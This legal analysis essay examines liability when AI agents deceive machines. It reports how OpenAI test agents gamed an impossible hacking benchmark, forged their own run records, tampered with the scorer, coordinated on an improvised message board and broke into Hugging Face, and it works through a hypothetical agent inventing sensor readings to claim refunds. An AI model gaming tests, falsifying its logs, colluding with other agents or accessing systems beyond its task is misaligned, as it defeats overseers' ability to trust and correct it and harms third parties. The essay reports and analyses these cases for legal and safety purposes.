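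English private law is already fairly close to Ayres and Balkin's position on accidental harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group that the Ministry of Justice supports, published a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. Its position, as summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), is that existing contract and tort law will cover most cases. Where there is no contract, liability will often depend on negligence, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

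Negligence is also difficult to claim when an agent misleads a machine. English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and the hotel chain lost only money. They are more willing to do so for a careless misstatement, but the victim must normally have relied on the statement, and it is unclear whether a program can rely on anything. A defendant might also argue that the agent's unexpected output broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the loss. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the Commission anticipates this argument. The argument should fail if the risk of such output is what made the deployment careless.

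Legislatures could extend objective standards to criminal law by creating negligence offences. The Mondaq article cites American food and drug law, under which company officers can be guilty of a misdemeanour without proof that they knew of the violation. A similar offence could apply to the wholesaler's manager, but it should have a different name from fraud and a much lighter penalty, because failing to supervise software is not the same as cheating a customer.

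Ayres and Balkin cite a more promising model, a bill on AI in finance that two US senators introduced in December 2023. The bill would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for certain securities violations, but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under a similar rule, the wholesaler could defend itself by showing that it checked each reading against the lorry's own tracker. That check would probably have stopped the false reading.

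## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although no human had told them to. OpenAI had developed the agents, put them into service and given them their tasks, so no separate deployer or user shares the responsibility. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's case rests on what OpenAI should have foreseen and does not claim that anyone intended the break-in.

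### An impossible test

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. Each agent had to break into target software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, OpenAI had told the models to hack but to stay inside the test environment.

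Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. The best account of what followed is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a software tool they all used, and turned it into a message board. Within five days, roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

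OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help.

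Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they no longer needed to find the answers to the test. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore worked on forging their records, replacing the target software with an easier version, and tampering with the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Wijk and colleagues conclude that its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked.

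OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small forged passages. This was machine deception, since the agents wrote false entries about their own conduct for a program to read. Under Judge Clarke's reasoning in the Ethereum case, the forgeries would be immaterial because the scorer never processed them. But OpenAI's staff and outside investigators also depend on such records to find out what agents have done, and a forged entry could mislead them.

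The three investigators had about 1,300 records, which were too long to read in full, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material. The investigators report that, apart from the removals they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used free access to AI models worth roughly $400,000.

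The finding about motive is based mainly on what the agents wrote while working, which is useful evidence but may not faithfully explain why a model acted. The text also shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining it anyway. A prosecutor would use notes like these from an employee to prove intent, but no human at OpenAI wrote them or, apparently, read them at the time.

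### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state statutes. The Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public authorities to end a public nuisance, traditionally something like a polluting factory that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

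The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved unpredictably, yet deliberately tested them without the safeguards used in its public products. It also alleges that the test environment was flawed and lacked proper oversight, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

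The state also alleges that OpenAI misled people. The company had assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but the state says it broke its own policies on both. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of those policies was its Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring.

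California is seeking a court order changing how OpenAI operates, an end to the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the break-in counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $5,000 together. The penalties would be substantial only if a court counted each attack, misleading statement or affected customer as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests its models could matter much more than the penalties.

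OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

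Pusateri's point about other companies has some support. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Its list of incidents includes a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia vote counts behind a paywall, both of which it attributes to Anthropic's models. But Pusateri's point is risky as a defence, because it is harder for OpenAI to claim that the break-in was unforeseeable if every laboratory has identified the problem.

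### Why California did not plead fraud or hacking

The break-in fits most of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) better than many cases of machine deception do. The agents used stolen credentials to enter systems that were closed to them, so they lacked authorization under the "gates-up-or-down" test in *Van Buren*. The Ninth Circuit's treatment of Perplexity's agent as a tool also strengthens the fit, because no customer was using the agents on OpenAI's behalf.

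The obstacle to prosecution is the mental element, because the CFAA's main offences require a person to have accessed or damaged a computer knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack the test's targets, which it was entitled to attack. A prosecutor could argue that the company therefore wanted hacking and got it, but that would not show that it intended them to hack anyone else. Similarly, a builder who carelessly writes down the wrong address does not intend his crew to demolish the house next door.

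OpenAI's unawareness of the attack makes intent even harder to prove. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice the attack until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. This delay is strong evidence of poor monitoring, which is how California uses it, but in a criminal trial the defence would use it to show that nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

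The state has a simpler reason not to sue under the CFAA. Federal prosecutors bring the criminal charges, and only someone who has suffered damage or loss can bring a civil claim, so the obvious claimant is Hugging Face.

Wire fraud has a similar problem. The agents logged in with stolen credentials, falsely presenting themselves as authorised users to get confidential information. But wire fraud requires an intent to deceive and cheat, and the theories of attribution that scholars have built around cases like *Quoine v B2C2* do not convincingly establish that intent when no human had it.

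The standard for "fraudulent" conduct under California's Unfair Competition Law is much less demanding. Courts ask whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public, and the state need not prove that the business meant to deceive anyone. California has also based its case on the deception of people rather than machines. OpenAI employees wrote the company's assurances about safeguards, and lawyers can question them about what they knew. The state therefore avoids the questions of what an agent intends and what a computer believes.

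This approach is limited by what OpenAI happened to promise. If a developer had run the same tests but said nothing about its safeguards, it would have misled nobody, and California would have to rely on its claims of unfairness and nuisance. The nuisance claim is also difficult, because a public nuisance must affect the community and the July attack was on one company. California argues in its complaint that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) mentions power grids and hospital systems among the state's examples. A court will have to decide whether that danger is concrete enough.

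Another plaintiff, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did try computer misuse law. It sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, in violation of the California hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity. LASST brings that claim through the Unfair Competition Law.

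LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But the hacking statute still requires LASST to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a company can deny knowledge without blaming the AI's autonomy. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

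As a private plaintiff, LASST must also show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident, which is a weak basis for a case about an attack on someone else. The attorney general, who sues on behalf of the people of California, does not have this problem. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face was not taking action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

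### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The most damaging evidence would be that OpenAI had already seen its agents escape. Bot Mutiny summarises the chronology in LASST's complaint. Agents had used the shared software tool to reach the internet by 26 May, and they took control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents soon built a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

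If this is right, OpenAI knew before the attack that its test environment had failed, and it started again after two days. It could reply that a problem with an internal tool is different in kind from an attack on another company. That reply is weaker because the agents had already reached the internet, though it also matters when OpenAI's staff found out. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but this does not establish that anyone noticed them in May.

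The figure of more than 80 losses of control has limited value on its own. A court would also need to know when OpenAI discovered each one and whether it resembled the July attack. An incident discovered in September, for example, could not have alerted OpenAI to the risk in June.

OpenAI also had some warning from its own published research. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned during training to pass coding tests without writing working code. When the researchers penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans. OpenAI therefore knew more than a year before the break-in that its models might cheat an automated test and conceal it, although the research did not involve an attack on an outside company.

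In the July incident, cheating spread between agents. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the information and ideas the agents came to share on the message board were ways to cheat. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. The investigators checked the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work originating from this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

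By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack. These events suggest that keeping agents apart improves safety as well as the accuracy of test scores. A developer that tests its agents only one at a time may badly underestimate what they will do together.

METR did not publish these findings until 26 August 2026, after the attack, so they cannot be used to show that OpenAI had been warned. They will be more useful as evidence against the next developer that lets its agents communicate. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so the findings do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

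How much warning is enough depends on the claim. For carelessness, it is usually enough that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. An agent that will do almost anything to pass a hacking test could obviously hack the wrong computer, so on the evidence so far, California has a good argument that OpenAI should have expected something like this. For fraud, even a very high risk would not amount to a plan to cheat Hugging Face.

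### Volkswagen's defeat devices

At the press conference about the lawsuit, Bonta said that the law was the same "whether it's a car or a toy". The car comparison may be closer than he intended, because Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests.

Regulators measured emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments correctly measured clean exhaust, but the result falsely implied that the car would run the same way on the road, just as the tracking tag misleads when a courier carries it to the hotel without the furniture.

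Emissions law banned the design itself, so nobody had to decide whether a test rig can be deceived. The US Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing a part with a principal effect of bypassing or defeating a vehicle's emission controls, if the person knows or should know that this is its use. EU Regulation 715/2007 defines a "defeat device" as an element of design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature in order to adjust the emission controls, and makes them less effective in normal driving. It bans these devices with a few exceptions, such as when one is needed to protect the engine from damage. A regulator can enforce these rules without proving that the software fooled a person or that the manufacturer meant to cheat.

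Prosecutors could still send people to prison only if those people were themselves guilty. At Volkswagen, engineers had designed the software to pass the test, and managers had concealed it from regulators. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. An American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison.

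The comparison shows that a legislature can ban cheating on a test without relying on fraud law. But a ban on a design can only be applied where there is a design to identify. An inspector who examined Volkswagen's software could find the instructions that recognised the laboratory. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to forge records or attack Hugging Face. The tendency came from training, and an inspector could not point to the part of the model that contains it. The "should know" standard of the Clean Air Act would be easier to borrow, because it depends on what the manufacturer ought to have found out about its product.

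The two companies also had opposite interests in the test. Volkswagen profited when its cars passed, whereas OpenAI was testing its own models and got inaccurate results when they cheated. But if regulators or customers began to rely on a developer's test scores, the developer would profit from a model that cheated to pass, and would have a reason not to check closely for cheating.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on the road with portable measuring equipment and finding far higher emissions than the laboratory had. A law for AI could similarly require developers to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in use, and make them liable for differences they should have discovered. This would be harder than measuring exhaust, because no single number shows whether an agent has behaved honestly. The comparison would also need records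 the agents cannot alter, since some of OpenAI's agents had learned to forge theirs.

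## Who answers for a deployed agent, worked through one example

OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, but most businesses buy their agents from another company.

Suppose a restaurant group buys crockery at $500 a crate, and each crate carries a shock sensor. The supplier has agreed to refund any crate that arrives broken. Its refund program pays whenever the group's system sends a valid order number and a shock reading above a set limit. The group has bought an AI agent from a developer and put it in charge of orders and returns. On the first of each month, the group's purchasing manager renews the agent's task of reducing crockery spending. In June the agent sends invented shock readings for 80 crates. The program refunds $40,000, though the crockery is intact and in use in the restaurants.

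### What the manager knew

Whether anyone has committed a crime depends mostly on what the manager knew when she renewed the task on 1 June. Consider four possibilities:

- She ordered the false readings.
- She suspected them. Refunds had tripled in May although the warehouse threw away hardly any plates. She guessed why and renewed the task anyway.
- She ignored a warning. In April the warehouse foreman had emailed her that the agent had claimed for three intact crates. She meant to look into it, never did, and had forgotten the email by June.
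- She had tested the agent carefully on several hundred past deliveries, found no false claims, and knew of no reason to expect any.

No court has decided a case quite like this, so the table contains predictions. It assumes the same events took place in England, Germany and the United States in turn.

| The manager | Fraud Act 2006, section 2 (England) | Section 263a (Germany) | Wire fraud (US) | CFAA (US) |
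|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Suspected it | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Possibly guilty, if she avoided finding out | Probably not guilty |
| Ignored a warning | Guilty only if she still realised the readings might be false | Guilty only if she saw the risk and accepted it | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Tested carefully | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

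The manager who ordered the false readings used the agent much as another fraudster might use a telephone. Under English law, a person can make a false statement to a device. Under German law, the readings are incorrect data, and a clerk who checked only what the program checks would have believed them. The readings are material even under Judge Clarke's strict approach in the Ethereum case, because the program would not have paid on true readings.

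She probably still has not violated the CFAA. The group had a valid login for sending readings, so its access was authorized under the "gates-up-or-down" test in *Van Buren*. The answer would change if the supplier had already withdrawn the login or the agent had used the haulier's password.

The manager's suspicion would count most against her in England, where it is enough to know that a statement might be untrue. She had a specific reason to doubt these refunds, and a jury could easily find it dishonest to keep collecting them. German law treats a person as acting intentionally if she sees that a result is possible and accepts it, but she must also be aiming for the financial advantage, as this manager was in seeking lower costs. An American prosecutor would need to show more, typically that she thought the fraud highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Cancelling the warehouse's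 monthly stock count would be good evidence of that.

The outcome for the manager who ignored an emailed warning depends on whether the jury believes she forgot it. Forgetting it would be careless, and none of these offences punishes carelessness. But the email is in her inbox with her reply, "will look into it", so the jury may conclude that she remembered it.

The group itself can also be guilty of a crime. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains a British offence that makes a large organisation liable if an associated person commits fraud to benefit it, even if no senior employee knew, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Associated persons include employees and agents, but "agents" here means people and companies, since software cannot commit the underlying fraud. The offence could make the group liable if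 a manager ordered the readings. It would not apply if the manager tested carefully, because nobody would have committed fraud.

### Getting the money back

The supplier can recover its $40,000 without finding out what the manager knew. It agreed to refund broken crates, and these 80 were intact, so the group received money it was not entitled to under the contract. Liability for breach of contract generally does not depend on fault. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose July statement deals with accidental harm, sees "no special difficulty" in contracts that involve AI.

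The group's best reply would rely on careless drafting in the contract. If the contract promises a refund "on receipt of a shock reading above the limit", the group could argue that the refund was due, much as B2C2 relied on Quoine's term that filled orders were irreversible. A court would probably interpret "reading" as a genuine reading, but the supplier would have to spend money arguing the point.

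The supplier can also claim back the $40,000 as a payment that was never due. Under section 812 of the German Civil Code, a person who obtains something at another's expense without a legal basis must give it back. English claimants in this position usually plead that they paid by mistake. This again raises the problem that a machine has no mind to be mistaken, and nobody at the supplier had a mistaken belief about the 80 crates because nobody there thought about them.

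The supplier could get round this by arguing that the agreed basis for the payment was that the crates were broken, and they were not. Or it could rely on its staff's general belief that the program refunded only broken crates. In *Quoine*, the majority thought a similar belief about how the exchange would work was not enough to undo a contract. The restaurant case should be easier, because the supplier wants to enforce its contract and recover money that the contract never required it to pay. An English court is unlikely to let the group keep the money just because a program paid it.

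So the supplier can win even if the manager tested carefully and nobody committed a crime. Its claim depends on whether the plates were broken, while a fraud charge depends on what a person knew or intended.

#### When the loss is more than $40,000

Suppose the supplier's engineers see 80 breakages in the June figures, conclude that the packaging has failed, and spend $200,000 redesigning it. The supplier would then want to sue for deceit. In England a person liable for deceit must generally pay for all the loss that flows directly from the lie, and the victim's carelessness does not reduce the damages. Here both the engineers and a program relied on the false readings. *Renault v FleetPro* supports a deceit claim even for the refund alone, and this supplier, unlike Renault, has suffered a loss.

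Deceit requires a guilty state of mind, though not caring whether a statement is true is enough. The claim should succeed if the manager ordered the readings, and probably if she suspected them, but should fail if she had tested carefully. The group would be liable for its manager's deceit, but the supplier could not instead treat the agent as a dishonest employee. Mishcon de Reya explains that the taskforce rejects vicarious liability for an AI because one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable. Under English law, this is a serious obstacle to the employee analogy that Gervais and Nay propose.

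The supplier has no contract with the developer. It might be able to claim in negligence, but its loss is purely financial and such claims rarely succeed. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. These views are consistent if different companies made the model and the agent. A company that sells an agent for handling returns should expect that the agent might make false claims, whereas the company that trained the underlying model has less reason to foresee a false claim for a refund on plates.

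The supplier's own conduct matters in negligence. In the taskforce's example, a court would probably reduce the damages of a driver who followed an AI's route knowing it was hazardous. A supplier that paid 80 claims in a month without looking at any of them could face a similar reduction, though it would have a stronger case than the driver if it had not known of any danger.

#### Product liability

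The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software but will not help the supplier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Only individuals can claim for their damage under it, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. The supplier is a company, and it has lost money. An individual seller could not recover a false refund under the directive either, because the loss is only money. The directive leaves contract claims and national fault-based claims intact.

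Product liability would matter more if the goods were chilled chicken and the agent invented a reading that the chicken had stayed cold. A diner who fell ill could claim against the agent's manufacturer without proving that anyone intended the lie or was careless. She would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect made her ill. If technical complexity made either point excessively difficult to prove, the court would have to presume it once she showed it was likely, though the manufacturer could rebut the presumption. The manufacturer could not reduce its liability by blaming the restaurant. If the restaurant group had substantially modified the agent before putting it into service, the group could count as a manufacturer.

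Her claim also depends on national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into their own law. Five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

### Laws that keep responsibility with people

The nonprofit LASST cites California's AB 316, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, against OpenAI. The law bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, and in the crockery case that bar would apply to the developer, the restaurant group and any consultant who adapted the agent for the group.

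Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Under the text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If the manager had tested the agent carefully, the group could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could use several hundred clean test runs to argue that nobody could have foreseen the false readings. The two arguments rely on much the same evidence, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

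AB 316 hardly affects the contract claim for the $40,000 and is more useful to victims who must prove fault. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on cases in which AI has coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

#### Electronic agents

American contract law covered automated transactions long before current AI. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. The official comments call such a program a tool and explain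 that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Section 9 of the model Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes acts of the person's electronic agent. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* follows that section almost word for word.

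The 80 readings are therefore the restaurant group's records, and it cannot disown them by saying that the agent wrote them. That doesn't mean the group lied. The Act leaves the effect of a record to its context and to other law, so a fraud claim still requires a person with a guilty state of mind. A claimant might quote the comments, which say that the "requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine", but that passage is about the intention to make a contract.

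The drafters also thought it conceivable that electronic agents would learn "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A company might one day argue that its agent has become too independent to be its tool. That argument would be risky for a business that wants to enforce its agent's contracts, because the same rules bind the other side to them.

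#### The executive order

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has no rule about who is responsible when an AI agent acts unprompted. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, or to further another crime while doing so. It creates no new offences, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out. One of its examples is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", and the word "employing" suggests that the drafters had a human user in mind. Nair's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (2026) goes beyond the text when it describes the order as treating agents as tools that people wield. The order uses the word "tools" only for cybersecurity products.

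The false shock readings appear to fall outside this priority. The order lists the wire fraud statute, but section 4 is about crimes that involve illegal access to a computer or damage to one, and the group's agent used a valid login. Prosecutors can still bring a wire fraud charge against a manager who ordered the readings.

### What the supplier can do

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the supplier's terms. Submitting a damage reading could then count as stating that the crate arrived broken, whether a person or a program sends the reading. The lack of such a rule helped the defendants in the Mango Markets and Ethereum cases. The sentence would also defeat the argument that the group earned its refund just by sending a high number.

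A company can enforce its user agreement against conduct that hacking law does not cover. Ropes & Gray describe the case of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a consent judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

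Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to prohibit automated agents explicitly and to make customers' consent to the terms conspicuous. A ban by the crockery supplier would rule out orders as well as damage readings, because the same agents send both.

The refund program should also act on the information it collects. If the supplier asks for a photograph of each broken crate but its program never examines the picture, a false photograph might be immaterial under Judge Clarke's reasoning, and the imagined clerk in German law would not have looked at it either. Comparing each claim with the haulier's sensor data would make the program harder to deceive and make any lie that still succeeded easier to prosecute. Sheridan and colleagues also recommend "transaction-velocity controls", which restrict how many transactions one account can make in a given time. These could have stopped the June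 claims after the first few.

Under section 10 of the model Act, if two companies agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that company may be able to avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. The supplier should therefore be wary of promising checks it doesn't plan to carry out. But the section covers errors in transmission, and a court might hold that an invented reading is not one, because it arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

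Identification helps the supplier prove whose reading it was. The model Act allows a company to use a security procedure as evidence of who sent a record. HTTP Message Signatures, a technical standard published in 2024, lets software sign its web requests with a cryptographic key. Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, on that standard so that shops could recognise approved shopping agents. Such a signature is much better evidence than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. It proves which key signed the reading but not that the reading is accurate, so the plates may still be intact. If an agent signs with somebody else's key, computer misuse law is more likely to apply.

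### What the restaurant group can do

The group should restrict what its agent can obtain, since it will have to pay back whatever the agent was not entitled to. The agent doesn't need to write shock readings, because the group could send them straight from the sensors to the supplier and let the agent decide only whether to file a claim. The group could also require a person to approve refunds above $2,000 a month. That requirement would make the group look more careful in a negligence case, and an approver who knew that a claim was false would be an ordinary defendant in a fraud case.

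Logs are the best evidence of what the manager knew. Test results and a record of her instructions would protect her if she had been careful, and would help to convict her if she had ordered the lie. The group should keep them where the agent cannot edit them, because some of OpenAI's agents forged their own records. A log that nobody reads can also hurt the group, because if it flagged three false claims in April, the supplier's lawyers will ask why the group did nothing.

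At the first sign of deception, the group should stop the agent's claims, preserve the records, tell the supplier and return the money. A manager who tested carefully is innocent on 1 June, but her position changes once she learns the truth. If she then lets the agent send more readings, she is in the same position as the manager who suspected the deception. If she tells the supplier that the June claims were genuine, she has lied to a person, and the case against her for that lie does not depend on whether a machine can be deceived. Keeping money she knows was paid by mistake can also be theft in England. In a civil case, a defendant that spent a mistaken payment in good faith can sometimes avoid repaying part of it, but this does not cover money it spent after learning of the mistake.

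Prosecutors may give the group credit for such controls. The US Department of Justice has told prosecutors to consider how well a company manages AI risks when assessing its compliance efforts. The department also has a new task force on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* reports that the task force memorandum imposes no compliance obligations, but that a senior official spoke of ensuring that companies "exercise vigorous internal controls".

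Reed Smith advises companies preparing for the EU directive to review indemnities, rights of recourse, responsibility for software updates, and insurance. The same list is useful for the group's contract with the developer. Returning the $40,000 costs the group nothing, because it should never have had the money. Its real losses are the investigation, the lawyers, any damages for the supplier's redesigned packaging, and perhaps the supplier's future cooperation. An indemnity that covers only refunds would cover none of these. The group should also make sure it can get the developer's logs, since it may need them to show why the agent sent the readings.

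### Cost, privacy and competition

Suppose inspecting a photograph takes $25 of an employee's time. Inspecting all 80 claims would cost $2,000, which is worthwhile when $40,000 is at stake. If the refund were only $15, for a broken mug, inspection would cost more than the refund, so a sensible retailer would examine a sample and pay most claims without inspecting them. German courts and Judge Clarke would then protect the retailer less, even though its choice was reasonable. A term that clearly states what each claim means reduces the problem at almost no cost, at least in a civil case.

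Logging and identifying agents also reveals information about people. A complete record of the agent's work could include the foreman's emails, staff rotas and photographs of warehouse workers. A supplier that can recognise each customer's agent can track which products it looks at and how long it takes to respond to a price. Most of this isn't needed to resolve a dispute about broken plates. The group could keep the claims, the sensor data, the manager's instructions and the test results for as long as anyone might sue, and delete the rest much sooner.

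The competition objection is the most serious, because a supplier that can identify an agent can also turn it away for comparing prices. Perplexity similarly describes Amazon's lawsuit as an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon can answer that it needs to know who is using its customers' accounts, and both companies may be right.

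The crockery supplier could avoid most of this dispute by asking agents for identification only when they claim money. An agent that hides its name while browsing may annoy the supplier, but it does not cost it $40,000. The supplier has a good reason to identify anyone who asks for a refund, and a rule limited to those claims would be hard to use against an agent that is only looking for cheaper plates.
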